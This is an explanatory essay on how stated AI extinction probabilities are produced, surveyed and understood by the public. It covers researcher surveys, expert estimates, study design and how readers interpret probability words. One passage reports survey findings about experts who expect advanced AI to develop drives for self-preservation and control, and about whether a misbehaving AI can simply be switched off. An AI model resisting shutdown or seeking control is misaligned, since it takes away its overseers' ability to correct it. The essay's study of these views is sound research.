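# Do stated catastrophe probabilities change what people believe and which policies they support?

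## What a stated probability is and how its effects are measured

A stated probability is a number or range that a speaker gives an audience for the chance of an event. Scientists and officials use such numbers to warn about climate change, pandemics and nuclear war, and AI researchers now use them to warn about their own work. In AI, a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe is usually called their p(doom), short for "probability of doom". It becomes a stated probability when they tell someone else. Researchers can then study whether listeners understand the number, change their own estimates or come to support different policies.

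The most widely seen case began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Axios covered both statements the next morning in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Its interview with Coxon, *Scoop* (2026), reported more than 115 million views for his post. Earlier resignations drew far fewer views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives 6.1 million for Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in May 2024 and roughly one million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic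 in February 2026.

Coxon wrote "could", and the 10% figure came from Hubinger. The enormous view count is therefore for a warning without a number, from someone who had left two months before any company equity vested, and an unknown number of the viewers never saw the 10%. The public was also already primed for such a warning. Lichtenberg points out that majorities of Americans had turned against new data centres that February and March, and OpenAI's leaders had issued alarming statements only days before the post. Any of these causes could explain a rise in public worry after 8 September.

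### What the number refers to

Two speakers can both say "10%" on quite different grounds. A car insurer's figure is a frequency, based on how often similar drivers had accidents. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, so astronomers use a model. They have recorded thousands of small impacts, and they use the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to extrapolate to sizes nobody has seen. Hubinger's figure is a judgement. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, sets out this division. It argues that AI extinction has neither a set of comparable past cases nor a working theory behind it, and that people wrongly give a guess more credit once it is stated as a number. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10% to 20%, more or less agrees about the basis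 for such estimates, calling them "a wild guess" in Scribner (2026), *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

A stated probability can be informative even if it is a guess. Someone who says a catastrophe "could" happen might mean a one-in-a-thousand chance or an even chance, while ">10%" rules out the former. But listeners may not take the number as a guess. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, people inside an AI lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe.

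The number also means little until the speaker names the event, the time span and the conditions. "Doom" is loose about the event: as Scribner notes, some people mean literal extinction, and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Time changes the figure a good deal. A 10% chance over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1.05% a year. If that yearly chance persisted for a century, the total would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. (Hubinger did not spread it evenly; GDN Online reports that Hubinger calls the risk from present models low and worries about later systems that improve themselves.)

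When stating a probability, speakers most easily leave out its conditions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked a Harvard audience for estimates on the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Hubinger's sentence includes no such assumption. A 10% estimate that already allows for government intervention is much more pessimistic than a 10% estimate that assumes there will be none, and it gives a listener a different reason to support regulation.

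### Five outcomes

Once a listener has heard and understood a stated probability, it could affect five things, and researchers often report one as though it were another. Estimated probability is how likely the listener thinks the catastrophe is. Concern is how worried the listener feels. Policy support is agreement with a specific measure, such as mandatory safety tests. Issue priority is how high the listener ranks the problem among all problems. Behaviour is what the listener then does, such as writing to a representative, changing a vote, or looking the subject up.

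Belief in a risk, the priority people give it, and support for policies to address it can differ. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June 2026. About 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but more than nine in ten of them, or 25% of all voters, did not put AI among their top two issues. Among all voters, 6% did. Support for policy can be high even when few voters make AI a priority. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards in late September.

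People can agree that an AI risk is "a global priority" without ranking AI above any other issue, so their agreement is closer to policy support than to issue priority. In a July 2023 YouGov poll that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% of American voters agreed with a sentence that called preventing extinction by AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of five countries in which the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

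Survey questions about concern don't measure how likely respondents think a catastrophe is. YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Two respondents could honestly answer "very concerned" even if one thinks extinction quite likely and the other gives it one chance in a thousand but finds even that unbearable because the loss would be total.

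People's concern about an event does not always match how likely they think it is. In April 2023, YouGov asked about likelihood and concern separately for nine possible causes of human extinction. For an act of God, 62% called it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were at least somewhat concerned about it. For AI, the two figures were 44% and 46%. Only 43% said they were concerned about the human race ending in general, while 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. YouGov's explanation is that naming a cause makes people more willing to say they are concerned. A warning might likewise raise concern by making the event easier to picture, without changing the listener's estimate of its probability. Researchers who want to know whether a stated probability has changed belief therefore have to ask people for a probability.

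### What each study design can show

In a survey experiment, researchers show different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the messages. YouGov ran a small experiment of this kind in the same April poll, dividing 1,000 citizens among three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. The basic question drew 57% support. A version that mentioned the open letter by technology leaders, which warned of "profound risks", drew 61%, and a version that added the critics' reply drew 60%. YouGov reasonably concluded that the wording had little effect, but with about 330 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference is about seven points, so the poll could have missed a modest effect. The letter's warning also gave no probability. To isolate the effect of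 a number, an experimenter would keep the speaker, event and time span the same and vary only the figure, say 1%, 10% and 50%, with another group that hears the warning without a figure. Few people have done this for AI.

Other researchers survey the same people before and after a message. A person's belief before the message is the prior, and their belief afterward is the posterior. Kestin and Soares used this method at the Harvard event in March 2026, where co-author Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Eighty-nine people answered both surveys, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The median rose twenty points because the answer options in the middle of the scale were twenty points wide. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61%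 of respondents did not change their answer.

Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the movement the arguments caused. Kestin and Soares note that the audience had chosen to attend and may have felt social pressure to report higher estimates. The audience also heard an hour of talk and discussion, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a number stated alone.

Landrum, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging*, show what can go wrong. They surveyed 935 Americans twice, a week apart, about medicinal cannabis. At the second survey people read one of three messages. Two reported scientific agreement that cannabis relieves chronic pain, and the control message mentioned only that research was under way. In all three groups, belief that cannabis works went down. Had there been no control group, the obvious conclusion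 would have been that the messages backfired. The fall among the controls points instead to the repeated questioning. The remedy is a subtraction:

effect of the message = (posterior − prior, message group) − (posterior − prior, control group)

Even this does not remove every problem, because answering the questions once can change how people take the message later. Landrum and colleagues therefore also recruited 610 people who had not seen the questions before. Only among them did a message that 97% of medical scientists agree beat one that cited substantial evidence. (The 97% here is a share of scientists, not the chance of an event.)

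A repeated poll, which asks the public the same question at intervals, can show that opinion changed but rarely why. On YouGov's concern question, 46% were concerned in April 2023 and 43% that November (YouGov, 2023), and YouGov found concern rising again during 2025. Small differences between polls are weak evidence that opinion changed. YouGov's question about a pause, in the version that mentioned the open letter, drew 69% support among 20,810 adults in early April 2023 and 61% in a poll later that month. The wording was the same, but the question appeared at a different place in the questionnaire and more days had passed since the letter.

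Most polls interview different people each time, so they measure only the net change in opinion. If a tenth of the public grows more worried and another tenth less, the result stays the same. A panel survey can detect these shifts because it interviews the same people again. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) covers a survey from June and July 2026 that included 1,241 of the 1,330 people in the previous round. Since the interviews ended in July, they could serve as a baseline for the September warnings, but they could not provide a control group because the whole country was exposed to the same news.

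Campaigners often prefer message-ranking tests, which are quick and yield a clear winner. Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans fifteen sets of four messages each, drawn from a pool of eighteen, and asked which message in each set would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition, and which least likely. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and existential risk ranked last of six themes. These rankings measure only relative appeal. Without a comparison group that saw no messages, they can't show whether any message, even the highest- or lowest-ranked, raises support.

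People also may not know what persuades them. In the COVID-19 studies reported in *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, participants rated several messages as more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then tested four of these messages in experiments, and none consistently changed intentions more than a standard public health message. AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* describes a larger study in which 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 laypeople did little better than chance at predicting the results of real message experiments.

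*The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* pools 40 studies and finds a correlation of .41 between how effective people think a message is and their attitude. Part of that correlation may arise because people rate highly the messages they already agree with. These ratings are probably best used to discard the weakest drafts before a proper experiment. An experiment that measures attitudes gives stronger evidence, even when behaviour is what matters. Across 317 studies, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* reports that a message's advantage over its rival was much the same for attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

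### Calibration and its stand-ins

It is harder to measure whether people's views move towards the truth than whether they change at all. The usual standard is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about three in ten of the days to which they give a 30% chance of rain. A common way to score single forecasts is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 when the event fails to happen and 0.81 when it does, and a lower average is better.

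Extinction forecasts can't be scored against outcomes. If humanity still exists in September 2036, that won't refute Hubinger's estimate, which gave survival a substantial probability, and if humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to score it.

A good record on other questions is only limited evidence that a forecaster's probabilities for very rare events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one perfect and one identical except that it never goes below 1%, so it overestimates the probability of every event rarer than that. They calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to identify the better one reliably by Brier score. That figure assumes the two forecast different events. If both forecast the same events, most of the noise cancels, and a rough calculation brings the number down to tens of thousands, which is still more than most people forecast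 in a lifetime.

To find out whether a warning has left people better informed, researchers have to rely on things they can check, such as whether listeners know what the experts said. Landrum and colleagues asked participants to pick out the main point of the message they had just read, and 93% of those who saw the 97% figure got it right. The equivalent for Hubinger's warning would be to ask people which number, event and decade it gave. People who disagree with the entire warning can still pass this test, as they should be able to.

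Researchers can also check whether a person's answers are coherent. The stated probability of extinction by 2036 should not be higher than that of extinction by 2100, and the probability of extinction from AI should not be higher than that of extinction from any cause. This check finds only contradictions between answers, so a p(doom) of 0.001% and one of 90% can both pass.

The last resort is to score forecasters on near-term events and trust the accurate ones on more distant events. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 partly did this. About half of its 170 participants were superforecasters, people with proven accuracy on short-term questions. The organisers also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts when the event is too far off to score directly. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats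 the tournament's forecasts of future biological catastrophes as the "gold standard", probably the best that exist. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring has worked elsewhere, for instance in predicting the effects of COVID-19 policies, but deny that skill carries over to an event with no precedent. They give the example of a forecaster with a good record on elections, who would not convince anyone that aliens were about to land.

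## Where the published AI estimates come from and how far they can be trusted

The term p(doom) started as a joke among people who worried about AI before most others did. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used it first, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk. For more than a decade, researchers used it as shorthand to compare how pessimistic they were. It reached a wider audience in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and two of the field's most eminent scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn about AI in public. By December the New York Times was calling p(doom) a "morbid new statistic", a phrase that *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) repeats. An Australian rock band named its record label after the term in 2024, and in September 2026 Hubinger's ">10%" introduced the idea to millions of people.

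Colleagues who compare p(doom)s can ask each other what they mean by doom. Newspaper readers can't.

### What the well-known figures refer to

The table below sets out nine estimates. Hinton's follows The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, and Axios reported those of Hubinger, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, who is Anthropic's chief executive. Bengio's wording appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). For the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, the source is Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. The most recent two, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, are in Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

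| Speaker | Date | Stated probability | Event | Time span and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | 2023 | Effectively zero | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | None given |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None given |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | Within three decades |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 2024 | 99% | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | None given |
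| Elon Musk | Undated | Up to 20% | Not defined | None given |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Marcus Williams | September 2026 | 70% | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving | 2026 | About 50% | Human extinction | None given |

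Only Hinton, Hubinger and Williams give both an event and a deadline. If the risk is spread evenly over the years, Hubinger's lowest estimate is higher than Hinton's highest, although the two sound similar. Hinton's 10–20% over thirty years works out to between 0.35% and 0.74% a year, and Hubinger's minimum is about 1.05% a year. Amodei's 25% could cover outcomes well short of extinction. His earlier range of 10–25% was for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", so the later figure may be the top of that range or the answer to a slightly different question.

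In June 2024 Hinton also gave two estimates at once, above 50% as his independent impression and 10–20% as his all-things-considered view, which takes other people's opinions into account. Both are honest answers to "what is your p(doom)?", and a journalist could quote either.

Bengio's 20% is one of the few estimates whose derivation is public. He started from a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level ability within a decade, and a better-than-even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity at scale. The product of these probabilities is more than 25%, so something else in his reasoning must have lowered the total. Even so, people can see where they disagree with him, which is hardly possible when they are given only the 20%.

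People also drop the conditions on these figures when they repeat them. Irving's 50%, as he put it on X in October 2026, assumed that someone creates superintelligence, but Klainerman's version omits that condition. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, then restates his estimate as the chance that AI destroys us by 2030. If the yearly risk were constant, the chance by the end of 2030 would be about 4%, and Hubinger would presumably put it lower because he worries mainly about later systems.

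### How a survey of AI researchers produces a figure

Asking thousands of researchers the same question removes some of this looseness. AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, ran the best-known survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, presents the 2023 results and appeared in a journal in October 2025. The 2023 survey went to people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Of 20,066 addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, or 15% of those with working addresses.

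To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on extinction, the survey invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received about $50. Everyone then had to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Later, each person saw one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, all about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

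| 2023 question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

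The headlines reported the median of 5%, which is the answer of the researcher in the middle. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against reading it as the share of researchers who expect disaster. On the second wording of the question, the mean is three times as high because a minority gave very large numbers. The middle half of the answers to that wording span 19 percentage points, so "researchers think there is a 5% chance" wrongly suggests that most of them agree on a figure near 5%.

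The answers are also inconsistent with one another. Losing control of AI is one way in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than the whole category, yet respondents gave it a higher median and mean probability. The gap between the means, 3.2 points, is about 2.7 times its standard error, and the 2022 survey showed the same order. Mentioning a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to believe. The five-way question also gave an inconsistent result. "Extremely bad" ought to include nearly everything in the other three questions, and the question assumes that the machines exist, which should raise the estimate. But its mean is the lowest of the four. Respondents had to divide their probability among five outcomes there, and perhaps some did not count disempowerment as extremely bad.

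Another problem with quoting these figures beside Hubinger's is that they may not refer to the same outcome. Hubinger was talking about the death of every human, but AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that it is unclear how much of the probability refers to literal extinction, and that write-in answers suggest the share may be low.

### Complaints about the wording

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections from researchers invited to take the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. His main complaint was that some questions told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, so almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that many respondents were doing careful risk analysis. Tim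 van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do.

Dietterich's point about the assumption applies only to the "extremely bad" question. The three direct questions did not include the assumption and produced higher means, so it probably did not inflate the famous number. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer. The one question that specified something about the mechanism drew the highest estimates, so more detail would not necessarily have lowered them. But because the estimates changed when the wording added a cause, they were not settled opinions about a defined event.

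Others suspected that worried people were more likely to reply. AI Impacts checked by looking only at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5%. That is good evidence that campaigners did not create the headline figure, but it is less reassuring about what the figure means, since these respondents had at most discussed the subject a few times. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suggested that the sample would lean towards junior researchers, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the "extremely bad" estimate. Mitchell's other criticism, that the six venues leave out the main conferences on AI ethics, remains valid.

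### Newer surveys

AI Impacts had still not released its 2024 results in October 2025, and nobody else has repeated the extinction questions on that scale. The largest newer survey deliberately left them out. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers from 4,260 researchers surveyed in June and July 2024. They argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain and divided they are, so they asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

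O'Donovan and colleagues measured something closer to issue priority, so their 3% does not contradict the 5% median. They also counted "alignment and control" as a separate worry, which another 4% named. The two teams' stated response rates aren't comparable. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which matches the share who started the survey, but the 4,260 answers they analysed come to 4.3% of the 99,516 people they invited.

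The newest probabilities come from a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the event was an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert's estimate depended heavily on the pace of AI progress:

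| Catastrophe by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If AI progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Here "slow" means AI remains a capable assistant, and "rapid" means it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Two experts who agree about the danger of each scenario could therefore give quite different p(doom)s because they disagree about how fast AI is improving. Readers can't tell from each expert's single published number whether the experts disagree about the danger or the speed.

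### The 2022 tournament

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report medians of 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, 2% among specialists in nuclear and biological risk, 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among 15 people who study existential risk in general. The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'.

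The groups were less sharply divided than their medians suggest. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts and from 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters. Shendruk notes that individual answers ranged from zero to about 75% within nearly every group. Researchers have since brought worried and sceptical forecasters together in structured exchanges to find out why they differ.

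In a side experiment in the tournament, college graduates who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for existential risk from AI. Another group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million. Since the examples and the answer format changed together, it is unclear which mattered more.

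AI Impacts doubts that the same effect distorts its own survey. It argues that someone whose real guess was 0.0001% but who felt obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1. It adds that many respondents gave answers well above 10%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express tiny probabilities. That seems right for people who already had an opinion, but respondents who had barely considered the question may have had no real guess to distort. Testing the lightning examples on AI researchers would be a fairly inexpensive way to settle this.

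### Whether the numbers mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people who forecast AI extinction have no special knowledge that makes their hunches "more credible than yours or ours or anyone else's", because they have no comparable past cases, no working theory and no way to build a track record on extinctions. Shendruk adds that a famous expert's p(doom) rests on the expert's reputation, and that combining many baseless numbers produces another baseless number.

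Grace and colleagues partly agree, writing that their respondents show signs of being inaccurate forecasters and that large shifts caused by small changes of wording make even the averages less reliable. They defend using the averages because averages of many noisy guesses have done well in other settings. But averaging only cancels errors that point in different directions, and researchers who read the same papers and work on the same systems may well share some errors.

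We can check a few of the survey's other predictions. In 2023 the respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel roughly twenty years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of AI-written mathematics manuscripts, cited by Klainerman, that includes solutions to open problems. The researchers badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, a subject in which many of them had some expertise. This weakens any claim that publishing on AI makes a person good at forecasting it, but it doesn't show that their extinction estimates were too low, since faster progress doesn't necessarily mean greater danger.

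The best reply is that doing nothing because nobody has stated a number is also a choice. For that reason, risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement (Price, 2024). *Big bang, low bar* gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the investigating commission, found that engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The fleet eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers' rough figure was close and the managers' figure was far too low.

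Boisjoly and his fellow engineers, though, knew the machine they were judging and had data on how its seals behaved in the cold. Price is right that the difference from AI is one of degree, but the degree matters a lot, because nobody has yet designed the system that would supposedly kill everyone.

Price asks how unlikely a disaster must be before we can ignore it. As a crude upper bound for a threat to the species, he uses the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights. The disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts hardly matters by that standard, since even the lower estimate, 0.38%, is 38,000 times too high. The wording of the question matters a great deal, because the graduates' answer was 5% under one wording, far above Price's threshold, and 1 in 15 million under the other, just below it. Anyone who uses these figures to show that the risk exceeds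 the threshold has to explain why the first wording is better, and nobody has done so yet.

Numbers make disagreement easier to see than words do. A superforecaster at 0.38% and an AI expert at 3% could both sign a statement calling extinction "unlikely" without noticing that their estimates differ eightfold. Precision can also carry real information. In 2018 the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts of geopolitical events to the coarser grades that phrases such as "likely" can express, and the rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. However, those forecasters were predicting events whose outcomes were soon known, and they had feedback to learn from. The result justifies asking for numbers in general, but it doesn't show whether the difference between 5% and 10% is meaningful when the event is extinction.

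In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace makes a more modest claim for the survey. People used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would be a good reason for the public to relax, and the survey shows that this is false. The answers only have to be sincere to show this, not accurate. Grace recommends treating them as rough estimates that call for proper investigation, and not acting on the exact figures. I think showing what researchers believe is the strongest use of the surveys, since they are decent evidence of that but very weak evidence of how likely extinction is.

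### What separates high estimates from low ones

To find out why experts differ so much, Field invited 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine learning conference, to take a survey, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements, so the results describe attitudes to the risk, not estimates of p(doom). The answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will lack goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The other group expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

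Respondents who were familiar with safety research were more likely to hold the second view. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of respondents knew this idea well or fairly well. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

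Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. But scepticism could just as plausibly be why people don't know them, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was only .23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of whom came through the fellowship programme that supported the study. Selecting respondents in this way can change the median a lot. For example, when 59 leading figures in work on existential risk answered a survey in February 2026, their median chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

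Field also tested whether arguments could change respondents' views. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages: an explanation of alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a vivid forecast of near-term superintelligence, an older essay on dangerous technologies, or a news article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the differences between the passages were too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people remained by the final part of the survey, roughly 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

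## How people read a chance given as a number, a word or a range

Even if ">10%" is a fair statement of what Hubinger believes, a newspaper reader still has to judge how large a danger that is. People make fairly regular mistakes in doing so. They read a speaker's words as numbers the speaker never intended, and they use certain numbers as though they were words.

Most of the evidence comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments, gives its authors a fixed set of probability terms, each with a published numerical meaning. Researchers can therefore check whether readers interpret a term correctly. When an AI researcher calls extinction "a real possibility", there is no published numerical meaning to check against.

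### What readers take "very likely" to mean

The IPCC's likelihood scale has seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" (a chance below 1%) to "virtually certain" (above 99%). Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested four of the phrases in between on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. Each volunteer read thirteen sentences based on the panel's 2007 report, including one about heat waves becoming more frequent. They gave their best estimate of the probability the panel meant, and the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with that meaning.

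Some volunteers saw only the sentences, others could also click to open the IPCC's conversion table at any time, and the rest saw a range of numbers printed beside each phrase. The table below gives the median estimates and combines the first two groups, which had no numbers in the text.

| Phrase | What the IPCC means | Median reading, no numbers in the text | Median reading, range printed beside the phrase |
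|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the median reader took both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean 33%. A quarter of the volunteers read "very likely" as less than 70%. Letting readers open a table that converts the words to numbers with one click helped only slightly. The share of volunteers' ranges that fell entirely within the IPCC's range was 6% without the table and 13.5% with it, excluding "more likely than not".

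The best-replicated finding on how people read stated probabilities is that they read the IPCC's probability terms, such as "very likely", as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study that found this in all 25 of its samples, which covered 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses. *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (Mother Jones, 2014) gives mean readings from this line of research of 62% for "very likely" and 41% for "very unlikely".

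Those means somewhat exaggerate the misunderstanding. The correct reading of "very unlikely" is near the bottom of the scale, so nearly all mistakes are upward, and a few careless answers of 80% raise the mean a good deal. The medians are less affected, but the median for "very unlikely" was still more than three times the IPCC's ceiling. The sentences may also have been hard to follow. Budescu and colleagues reworded four of them to get enough uses of "unlikely", which left one with the claim that it was "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". A reader who lost track of the double negative would have given a high number. But volunteers gave similar numbers for the other sentences with the same phrase, so this probably isn't the main cause.

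Vagueness about an event also affects how people read its probability. Volunteers gave "likely" a significantly higher number in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights, cold nights and cold days" than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level. Budescu and colleagues note that the sentences differ in other ways, including how severe the event is, so vagueness may not be the whole explanation. They still recommend defining the event precisely before attaching a probability to it, and "doom" is far from precise.

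Organisations also define the same phrases differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three official scales, in which "likely" means 66–100% for the IPCC, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% for NATO. American intelligence analysts use "very unlikely" for chances of 5–20%, so Hinton's 10–20% would be "very unlikely" in an intelligence report but only "unlikely" in a climate report.

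The gap between what a probability word is meant to convey and how people read it may be widest in medicine. European guidance reserves "rare" for side effects that affect between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* pools earlier studies and finds that people take the word to mean about 10%, at least 100 times the frequency in the guidance.

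Experts are no better at agreeing on what these words mean. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran the office that produced it, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Kent later lamented analysts' reluctance to state their confidence explicitly, and that reluctance largely persists.

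### Printing the number beside the word

Printing the range next to the word helps people read it as the IPCC intends. In the Illinois experiment, it cut the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%. In the multinational study, the improvement was largest for the extreme phrases. The share of readings that fitted the IPCC's definition rose from 19% to 37% for "very likely" and from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely". It rose by ten points for "likely" and by six or seven for "unlikely". Readings in different languages also became more alike.

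Other researchers have found the same with other vocabularies. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested 924 people online with statements that used the American intelligence scale. Some saw the numbers in brackets in the text, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", while others had to click or hover to see them or got no guide. Only the bracketed numbers helped substantially. Readers who saw them chose numbers that matched the official meaning 66% of the time, compared with 32% for people who had no guide. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, found in an experiment with 1,202 people that both numbers alone and words with numbers produced better agreement than words alone on three measures. The EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviews the research on the IPCC's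 scale and reports that all of it criticises using words alone.

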